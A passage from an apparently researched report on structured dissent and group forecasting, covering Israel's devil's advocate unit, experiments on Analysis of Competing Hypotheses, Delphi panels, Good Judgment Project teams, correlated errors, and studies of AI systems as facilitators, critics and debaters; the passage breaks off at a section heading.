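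US agencies still teach a structured debate called Team A/Team B. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed several of the techniques analysts now use, regretted the name because it reminded him of predictable failure and trench warfare between old opponents.

### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent office to argue against its own assessments. The office is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems true."

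The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 television report about the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The prevailing Israeli assessment was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the Devil’s Advocate Unit disputed this four times in September. The officer sent notes to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26, and also argued the point at military intelligence's yearly strategy meeting on September 26 and in a weekly discussion with the service's chief on September 27.

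The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. This argument was about Hamas's motives, and the reported warnings included no date, method or scale for the attack.

The account comes from a letter that the officer wrote on December 3, almost two months after the attack. The dated notes make it more than a recollection, but the officer had a strong interest in showing that the unit had done its job. If the account is accurate, the procedure worked as designed in giving the critic access to the top of the organization. The critic used that access repeatedly, but the assessment stayed the same.

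The unit's assigned role was to disagree, which may have made its warnings easier to ignore, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The Times of Israel reports that the army also misread or ignored information from other sources, including soldiers whose job was to watch the border and report what they saw.

### Why a reader may discount a standing critic

A decision-maker can have good reason to give little weight to someone whose job is to object. How much a warning should change a forecast depends on how much more often the source gives one before an attack than at other times. In terms of odds,

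odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | attack) ÷ P(warning | no attack).

Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 2 percent. A devil's advocate unit warns before 90 percent of attacks, but also in 60 percent of quiet months, because its job is to argue against what other analysts believe. An ordinary analyst warns before 30 percent of attacks and in 1 percent of quiet months. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 such months.

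| | Unit | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the 200 months with an attack | 180 | 60 |
| Warnings in the 9,800 quiet months | 5,880 | 98 |
| Chance of an attack after a warning | 3% | 38% |
| Chance of an attack after no warning | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The unit catches three times as many attacks as the analyst, but its warning raises the probability of an attack only from 2 to 3 percent, while the analyst's raises it to 38 percent. A reader who gives little weight to the unit's warning and acts quickly on the analyst's may therefore be reasoning correctly. Because the unit criticizes habitually, its silence is more informative than its warning, lowering the probability from 2 to 0.5 percent.

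Repeating the warning adds less evidence than independent warnings would. Four independent warnings from the unit would each multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability to about 9 percent. Four statements of the same argument within a week are not independent, so a reader's estimate should stay much closer to 3 percent.

However, even a small increase in the probability of an attack can justify an alert. If an alert would prevent a loss 40 times as large as the burden it imposes, it is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 2.5 percent, so the unit's warning is enough. But the army would then be on alert in about 60 percent of months, and the burden of each alert may grow as soldiers tire of them.

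A warning can also include reasons that readers can check, and a new fact or a flaw in the main assessment should count no matter who points it out. The calculation applies to readers who respond to the unit's warning without examining its argument. Busy officials may often read this way, so a critic has reason to lead with something they can verify.

Nobody knows the actual rates for the Israeli unit, because the public record consists of a few dramatic cases. Historians and journalists study what agencies wrote in the weeks before a disaster, but they seldom count how often the same office predicted a war that never came. In a history of a surprise attack, a critic who warned constantly can look the same as one who warned rarely but with good judgment. A devil's advocate's successful warning also looks like a false alarm if it persuades an army to reinforce a border and the enemy then calls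 off its attack.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Controlled tests avoid this selection problem, since the researchers know the right answer and can compare analysts who use a technique with those who don't. Most of the tests on intelligence problems concern Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Analysts using ACH challenge their own favorite explanation by comparing the same evidence with every alternative, without needing a second person to disagree.

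The analyst sets up a table with mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover all the possibilities as columns, and the relevant evidence as rows. Working one row at a time, the analyst rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. The analyst then removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they don't help to choose between hypotheses. Next, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusion and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

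Here is how the table might have looked in October 1973, with invented ratings and just two hypotheses:

| Evidence | Syria plans to attack | Syria fears an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian forces mass at the front | +2 | +2 |
| A Syrian officer speaks of fear of Israel | −1 | +2 |
| Syria's president is normally cautious | −1 | +1 |
| Egypt holds military exercises at the same time | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

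The first row does not affect the result because it fits both hypotheses. The other rows contain less evidence against the hypothesis that Syria was afraid, so ACH favors the wrong answer. If the analyst had rated the Egyptian exercises −2 instead of −1, the hypotheses would have tied. The instructions do not define the boundary between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent".

In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), Heuer counted only the negative ratings because people collect support for what they already believe, and much of that support would fit other explanations as well. But this rule discards useful information. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favor and one strong point against it scores −2, so it loses to a hypothesis with nothing in its favor and one mild point against it, which scores −1. In intelligence work, a single contrary fact seldom rules out a hypothesis,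 such as that an attack is planned. ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before the evidence came in.

In 2010, when colleagues suggested testing ACH, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to show its value. A 2009 US government manual had called ACH highly effective without citing evidence.

### A test with fifty analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 trainees at a British intelligence organization, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a test problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

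The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the region's population. For each tribe, the analysts read how common 12 traits were, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, and they knew which of these traits the man had.

A correct solution uses Bayes' theorem. This means multiplying each tribe's share of the population by the probability that a member would match the man on each trait, then rescaling the four results to add up to 100 percent. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the probabilities are 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent. The third tribe, the Conda, is therefore the most likely, although the fourth is the largest.

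| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how informative each trait was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

About a third of each group found the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. ACH did make analysts pay more attention to which traits were informative, and far more of them checked how sensitive their conclusions were to their assumptions. But they mostly ignored the population shares, which are not part of the technique. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the ACH rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence for and against, as the untrained analysts did, and this was arguably the better method.

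Few analysts followed ACH's central rule, so the experiment can't show what the rule would do, and ACH could still help those who follow it. But an agency deciding whether to pay for the training needs to know what analysts do afterward, and few of these followed the rule even though they had just completed the course and had written instructions in front of them.

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the untrained group. The ACH group missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the untrained group by 21. With only 25 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. These results are good evidence against a large benefit from ACH on this kind of problem, but only weak evidence of harm.

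The ACH group judged how useful each trait was much better than the untrained analysts did. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. Among the untrained analysts, people who judged usefulness better were also more accurate about the tribes, but in the ACH group they were hardly any more accurate. The technique seems to have helped people evaluate the evidence but given them a poor way to combine it.

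### Repairing the numbers afterwards

The researchers also tried to improve the forecasts by arithmetic alone. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so each loses 5 points. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected forecasts reduced the error to 9 points, and averaging just three gave most of that gain.

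Statistical correction appears to have helped far more than structured thinking when judged against the uncorrected error of 23 points, but its results also need to be compared with simple guesses. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 25 percent for every tribe would have missed by 13.5 points on average, less than the typical analyst even after correction. Someone who copied the population shares would have missed by 9.5 points, almost matching the corrected average of all 50 analysts. Much of the improvement came from removing impossible totals and extreme answers. When the researchers applied the same correction to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount.

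However, averaging more analysts' forecasts brought the combined forecast closer to ranking the tribes correctly, while averaging more sets of random numbers did not. This suggests that the analysts knew something about the order that was hard to see in any one person's answers. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help.

These corrections require few resources and can be combined with any form of dissent. But the experiment tested only one problem with one set of right answers, so it can't show which correction works best in general.

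The test problem was also much tidier than real intelligence work, where sources lie and nobody supplies a complete list of hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on harder problems when it fails on an easy one. But one of ACH's main purposes is to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise overlook, and this problem listed all four. The test is most informative about how people combine evidence, and it provides little evidence on whether ACH would have made someone in 1973 take an Egyptian attack seriously.

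Earlier tests of ACH were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others with 24 people. ACH made participants without analytic experience less biased toward their first hypothesis, but it did not help experienced participants, who were less biased to begin with. In another 2008 experiment, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH. Groups whose members started with similar beliefs showed more bias than groups whose members disagreed. That fits the findings on real dissent in the pilot-selection experiment, although nine groups are too few to prove much.

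### Why reviewers disagree

ACH is one of many structured analytic techniques that US agencies teach, and reviewers disagree sharply about their value. Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock set out the main case against them in 2018. Mandel also worked on the tribe experiment, the most careful test, so it is not entirely independent of the critique.

One of their objections is that the techniques treat each bias as if it ran in one direction. Training warns analysts against overconfidence but not underconfidence, so a correction can overshoot. Devil's advocacy has the same risk. Suppose a group gives 95 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time. A critic who lowers its forecasts to 85 percent reduces the avoidable part of its expected Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.0025. Another group gives 70 percent to events that happen 85 percent of the time. Lowering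 its forecasts by the same 10 points, to 60 percent, raises the avoidable part from 0.0225 to 0.0625. This is a practical concern, because Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts had been underconfident in real strategic forecasts.

Their other objection is that structured techniques can add noise, meaning random differences between people's judgments, or between one person's judgments at different times. Breaking a problem into dozens of small ratings may look rigorous, but each rating is another chance for analysts to be inconsistent. The tribe experiment supports this. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

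*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart 2015), a doctoral dissertation, is much more favorable. It draws on a sample of more than 2,000 studies and finds moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy, and it concludes that conflict tends to improve analysis. It also finds that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is a problem for ACH because the method emphasizes looking for disconfirming evidence. The dissertation predates the tribe experiment.

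The favorable verdict on devil's advocacy rests much more on management research than on intelligence work. The evidence usually cited for it includes Schwenk's experiments and the hidden-profile study by Waddell and colleagues. Some of these experiments used tasks with correct answers, but the participants were not intelligence analysts forecasting what a foreign government would do. The reviewers are therefore partly answering different questions. There is fair evidence that an assigned critic can improve a group's decision on a business exercise, but almost none on whether one makes an intelligence forecast more accurate.

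Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at a US agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. Those with more training, or a higher opinion of the techniques, were more likely to use them. Time pressure made no significant difference, although analysts often cite lack of time as their reason for not using them.

### RAND's review of finished reports

RAND, a US research organization, tried to evaluate the techniques in use. Its researchers read 63 intelligence products for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017). Of these, 29 came from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint estimates, and 20 from a mixed set by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only 18 of the 63 showed any use of a structured technique.

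Those 18 covered a wider range of possible outcomes and consequences than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. Some of the others were still excellent, and some that used a technique did not explain the reasoning behind it. Artner and colleagues present the study as a pilot and do not generalize from it.

The finding about outcomes is weaker than it first appears. Ten of the 18 products used alternative scenarios, a technique that naturally leads a paper to cover more outcomes. The reviewers could also see which papers used a technique, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for topics that were already uncertain. Most importantly, the study did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. Considering more possibilities helps policymakers prepare for them, but it can make a forecast worse if analysts give the unlikely ones too much probability. Artner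 and colleagues cite two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and a coauthor replied that the agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen.

Formal dissent also rarely reached the finished product in this sample. None of the 63 papers used a devil's advocate, and only one used a Team A/Team B debate. Artner and colleagues thought that paper should have made clear whether the two teams actually disagreed or were playing parts, and should have listed events that would show which side was turning out to be right.

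A more recent RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), suggests a way to fill that gap. It recommends adding methods from forecasting research, such as precise questions and numerical probabilities, to the agencies' existing techniques, to complement scenarios and red teams rather than replace them. There is some evidence that the numbers would help. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that analysts' forecasts in a classified prediction market, where they could see the group's combined estimate, were substantially more accurate than forecasts the agencies produced in the usual way.

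Numerical forecasts would also provide a track record, which case histories lack. If a devil's advocate unit had to attach a probability and a deadline to every warning, readers could eventually count its hits and false alarms and decide how seriously to take the next one. However, the unit would need to keep its strongest case against the prevailing view separate from its members' estimate of how likely that case is to be true. An officer whose job is to argue that war is coming may privately put the chance at 5 percent or at 50, and readers cannot tell which from the argument alone.

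## Exchanging reasons in Delphi panels and forecasting teams

Each member of a Delphi panel or forecasting team gives a numerical estimate and can defend it. Members can then weigh each other's reasons, and researchers can later score every member against the outcome. Experiments with these groups are therefore more directly relevant to forecasting than experiments with business plans. However, nearly all the experiments with panels and teams used questions whose answers were already known or would be known within about a year.

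### A Delphi round, step by step

RAND designed Delphi in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list its four essential features as anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a final forecast calculated from the members' separate estimates. Suppose a facilitator asks five specialists how likely a government is to pass a certain law this year:

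1. Each specialist privately writes down a probability. The five answers are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 percent.
2. The facilitator tells everyone the median, 30 percent, and the quartiles, 20 and 40 percent, without naming anyone.
3. The two people outside the quartiles explain themselves anonymously. The one at 80 percent writes that parliament has already scheduled the final vote.
4. Everyone reads the explanations and privately revises their estimate. Nobody loses face by changing their mind, because nobody else knows who gave which answer.
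5. The facilitator takes the median of the new estimates, or runs another round if people are still moving.

Many laboratory versions skip the explanations and report only the median. The table shows invented results for both versions.

| | First estimate | After seeing only the median | After also reading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Specialist B | 20% | 25% | 45% |
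| Specialist C | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Specialist D | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Specialist E | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Highest minus lowest | 70 points | 30 points | 40 points |

When panelists see only the median, their forecasts move much closer together, but the median stays at 30 percent. When they hear the news about the vote, it rises to 60 percent. This reduces the median's squared error from 0.49 to 0.16 if the law passes, but increases it from 0.09 to 0.36 if the vote slips into next year. Exchanging reasons therefore helps only if the persuasive reasons are also good ones.

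### Delphi's record

Rowe and Wright counted 16 studies that compared Delphi with averaging separate estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about the same in two. In nine comparisons with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five, less accurate in one and about the same in two, while the remaining result depended on the task.

Only five of the 12 studies that favored Delphi reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analyzed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been due to chance, or only under some conditions. Parenté and colleagues (1984), for example, found that Delphi improved forecasts of *when* an event would happen but not of *whether* it would. That is a drawback for forecasting AI risk, where much of the dispute is about whether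 an event will happen.

Most of the panelists were students, and some answered almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright suspect that this makes Delphi look worse than it is, since people who know nothing about a subject have no useful reasons to exchange. In a 1971 experiment, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. But a 1975 study found that Delphi did better than meetings on almanac questions and worse on forecasts, so almanac questions could also make Delphi look better than it is.

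The best argument for including reasons comes from Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment. Before revising their estimates, some panelists saw averages, some read reasons without averages, and some saw neither. Those who read reasons changed their estimates the least, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their estimates.

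Rowe and Wright suggest stopping a Delphi panel after about three rounds. In one study accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped improving after the fourth. Panelists' estimates usually converge over the rounds, but Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to force a consensus when panelists have good reasons for their different forecasts.

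### Good reasons or a large majority?

Later work was less encouraging about how panelists use reasons. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) found that panelists who exchanged written reasons for their forecasts of Australian rules football moved toward the majority whether or not it was right. George Wright co-wrote both this study and the 1996 experiment, so the difference does not come from opposing research groups.

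Following the majority can be sensible. If nine people are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 73 percent of the time. But a panel that always follows its majority cannot benefit when a minority knows better, which is when people want structured dissent to help.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tried to separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of how many people hold a view. They call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it makes a forecast more accurate. They asked 252 people recruited online ten short-range yes-or-no questions. Participants answered each question, explained their answer and stated their confidence. They then read between 6 and 18 answers that other people had given earlier and could revise their own.

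The researchers always showed participants two answers that disagreed with theirs for every one that agreed. Because the majority opposed participants whether they were right or wrong, it gave them no clue to the correct answer, and those who wanted to improve had to judge the reasons. Some participants saw one reason for each side, reworded from answer to answer, while others saw up to three.

People were least likely to change their minds when the simulated group had 10 members, counting the participant, and more likely to do so with 7 or with 13 to 19. These differences were small, but larger when participants saw several reasons per side. The larger groups mostly repeated the same reasons, so people who changed their minds in those groups were probably responding to repetition.

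The researchers measured virtuous change by giving each participant a point for every switch from a wrong answer to a right one and subtracting a point for every switch from right to wrong. Participants changed their answers more often in larger groups than in groups of ten, but group size had no effect on the score, so the extra changes did not make them more accurate.

Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their minds more often. Each extra point multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.03, so ten points multiplied them by about 1.3. Participants' confidence before reading the other answers made no significant difference to whether they switched. This counts against one explanation of why Delphi should work, that people who know less feel less sure and therefore move more.

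The experiment shows how people respond to a majority designed to be uninformative. The majority in a real panel usually carries some information, so the same habits would do less harm there.

### Forecasting teams in the Good Judgment Project

Forecasting teams discuss more freely than Delphi panels. The strongest evidence about teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research group that created the superforecaster category. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 questions about world politics that stayed open for an average of 102 days.

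In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25. In the second year, they dropped the condition in which people worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and limited teams to 15. They separately varied whether people took a 45-minute course in probability. Team members still made their own forecasts, but could share news, explain their reasoning and criticize each other's.

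The researchers also taught team members to hold each other to high standards of evidence, explain their forecasts, and give constructive criticism. They thus made everyone responsible for criticism instead of assigning it to one person.

The table gives average Brier scores for people who did not take the probability course, grouped by when they made the forecast. The scores use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

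| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Teams did about 10 percent better than individuals overall, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds*. Seeing other people's numbers without their reasons helped much less than joining a team, which fits Rowe and Wright's experiment.

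The team advantage tended to grow as the deadline approached, probably in part because news accumulates and teammates share it. Among people who had taken the probability course, the second-year gap was 0.02 in the first week and 0.08 in the last. Forecasters asked about AI catastrophe by 2100 are still far from the deadline, so teamwork will probably help them less than the 10 percent figure suggests.

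The comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the teams also received the extra training and saw how their team ranked against others. People who commented more were more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and good forecasters may have had more to say. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, an analysis of forecasting teams' conversations, found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned more explicitly in probabilities. Nobody assigned teams to be more or less cooperative, so success may have made them cooperate more.

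*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams beat people working alone in all four years of the tournament. It attributes more than half of the improvement to lower noise, meaning that members' judgments became less erratic. This benefit differs from having a dissenter expose a shared mistake.

Teams could still be badly surprised. On one question, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, based on how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single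 result doesn't show that the teams reasoned badly, because an event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

### Did the teams forecast better or choose better?

Participants could choose which questions to answer and when. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) argues that these choices distorted the results. A person can look skilled by answering easy questions or waiting until the outcome is nearly clear.

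A reanalysis of the first two years used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability from their answers. After controlling for strategic responding and other extraneous variables, the reanalysis found that the apparent benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from everyone else in their strategic responding, which makes it harder to tell how much of their success came from better judgment.

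Timing could plausibly matter this much. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 on forecasts made in the first week and 0.31 on those made in the last. This 0.13 difference is larger than any gap between individuals and teams in the table.

The original study had already partly addressed this objection by comparing people's scores with other scores on the same question, which reduces the advantage of choosing easy questions. The benefit of teams also remained significant after the researchers controlled for when people first forecast and how often they updated. The two analyses differ on what remains of that benefit after adjustment, so the answer depends on the statistical model.

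In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Barbara Mellers replies that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at selecting questions and timing forecasts. A statistical analysis that holds updating constant could also remove a real benefit of teams. Team members made 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.3 for people working alone, and if a teammate's news caused someone to update, that update is part of what the team contributed.

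Which side is right depends partly on what the forecasts are for. An investor can benefit from knowing which uncertain bets to decline, but someone estimating the risk from advanced AI can't switch to an easier question or wait until the outcome is close. The relevant evidence for AI risk is therefore how well teams forecast when everyone answers the same questions at the same time, which the tournament did not test directly.

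Mellers proposed to test it in an adversarial collaboration with Hauenstein and colleagues. Every participant would forecast every event within the same period, and the researchers would vary training and teamwork. In August 2026 the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School still listed the project as a funded research proposal, and the two sides do not appear to have published any results.

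*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the benefit of the probability course. It compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who did not. The course led people to use more statistical reasoning and more facts in their explanations, but it did not reliably make their forecasts more accurate. Judges who rate a debate by the quality of its arguments could therefore see an improvement even when the forecasts are no more accurate.

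### When discussion helps and when it hurts

Smaller experiments give some idea of how discussion affects estimates. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students to estimate 16 quantities, such as the share of US land that Texas occupies. Some worked alone and answered each question twice. Others answered privately, discussed the question online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, then answered again.

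People in groups improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while people working alone did not improve on any. After the discussion, those in groups were more accurate on 11 questions than those working alone. Their estimates also moved closer together on at least 13 questions.

Gürçay and colleagues describe the process with a simple formula. In a group of n people, someone who thinks that c of the others will do worse makes a second estimate of

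(c/n) × own first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group's median first estimate.

In a group of ten, a person who guessed 20, expected to be more accurate than four others and then saw a median of 40 would move to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32. The group's forecast improves if its most confident members are also its most accurate, because they change their estimates less while the others move toward them. The formula has no term for the quality of anyone's argument, and the 2023 experiment on virtuous change gives little reason to assume that less accurate people will change their estimates more often.

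The result appears to contradict a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues, who concluded that people who saw each other's estimates were no more accurate than people who worked alone. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that seeing numbers without reasons was not enough to improve accuracy. But Gürçay and colleagues measured individuals' accuracy, whereas Lorenz and colleagues compared groups' combined estimates. The group-error identity implies that members' average error can fall as they converge, even if the group forecast doesn't change, so both findings could be correct.

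*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) found that discussion could make pairs more or less accurate than the average of their separate estimates. On questions with a very wide range of possible answers, discussion helped pairs catch enormous errors. When the answers had natural limits, pairs who estimated separately before talking did about as well as simple averaging. Pairs who talked without first making their own estimates did much worse, because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

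Probabilities can only range from 0 to 100 percent, which suggests that two forecasters would gain little from discussion beyond what they would get by averaging their forecasts. Very small probabilities may be an exception. Forecasts of 0.12 percent and 20 percent differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and discussion could expose a gross error of that size.

### How early disclosure makes errors correlated

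Averaging forecasts works because people's mistakes partly cancel. If the first speaker influences everyone else, the others copy some of that person's mistake, and the copied part no longer cancels.

Suppose ten forecasters make private estimates with independent errors that average out to zero, and each has an expected squared error of 1. The expected squared error of their mean is 1/10, or 0.1. Now suppose one of them speaks first, and each of the other nine reports a number halfway between their own estimate and the speaker's. The speaker's error now has a weight of (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55 in the group's mean, and each of the other errors has a weight of 0.05. The group's expected squared error is

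0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.

The nine who listened each cut their own expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, yet the group's error more than tripled. All nine could truthfully report that hearing a colleague had helped.

More generally, if each of n forecasters has an error variance of v and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean has an expected squared error of

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

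Adding people reduces only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand forecasters cannot bring the group's error below 0.3v.

Data from the Good Judgment Project show signs that forecasters who discuss questions together make more of the same errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual accuracy, it found that two teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams, and three teammates 1.21 times as often as three from different teams. People who had only taken the same training shared no extra errors. The project may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the shared discussions might not be the whole cause.

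Sharing information also changes how best to combine the forecasts. If several people each say 70 percent because of different evidence, their combined evidence supports something higher than 70. Statisticians correct for this by extremizing, or pushing the average away from 50 percent, perhaps from 70 to 90. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues found that large crowds of independent forecasters needed a lot of extremizing, ordinary teams needed less, and superforecaster teams needed none because they had already shared what they knew. Someone with 15 forecasters can let them pool their evidence by talking, or keep them apart and extremize their average, which replaces some of that pooling. The scores of individual team members don't show which would produce the better group forecast.

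In a Delphi panel, experts give their first estimates privately, so the facilitator has an average of independent judgments on record before discussion begins and can later check whether discussion improved on it.

### AI systems as critics, facilitators and debaters

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether large language models can improve group decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose among job candidates in a hidden-profile task. A model summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. Groups agreed on the right candidate 56.5 percent of the time with this help and 32.6 percent without it. Because the model did all three, the experiment does not isolate the effect of its dissent.

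A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups, averaging about five people, chose a city for a sporting event. Facilitation got groups to share more information, but neither a human facilitator nor OpenAI's GPT-4o significantly affected the final choice. The experiments used different tasks and group sizes, so the conflict between their results remains unexplained.

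A model that plays devil's advocate might make it easier for people to dissent. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI critic made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought the extra mental effort was not worthwhile if the outcome stayed the same.

Debate between AI systems has shown clearer benefits for people judging factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after watching AI systems argue opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, 8.6 percent of judgments went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9 percent after a consultation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but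 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that weaker AI models acting as judges may not benefit in this way. The COVID-19 claims had known answers, so an honest debater could point to existing evidence, which someone arguing about a forecast often cannot do.

The closest test on human forecasting used an AI agent that supplied information instead of criticism. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) had groups of four or five baseball fans forecast games in four-and-a-half-minute discussions. In half of the discussions, the agent looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and added facts to the chat. The agent reduced the groups' average error by 25 percent when they predicted the winner and the margin, but had no detectable effect when they predicted total runs.

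Bookmakers publish odds on these games, so an agent with web access may have helped by finding existing forecasts or the facts behind them. The difference between the two kinds of question fell just short of statistical significance, so it is unclear whether the agent helped with only one. Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, which develops the agents.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 26 teams of three forecast 30 real prediction-market questions, some with a language model and some without. The people's abilities, rather than the models' benchmark scores, predicted how well the combination worked. The model served as an assistant, and participants decided how to use it. Neither forecasting experiment tested an AI system whose job was to argue against the group's probability.

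AI systems also criticize each other's work, with mixed results. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that different AI models improved their forecasts after reviewing each other's, but copies of the same model did not. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that mutual critique did not reliably make teams of AI agents behave more safely.

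## Adversarial collaboration between scientists

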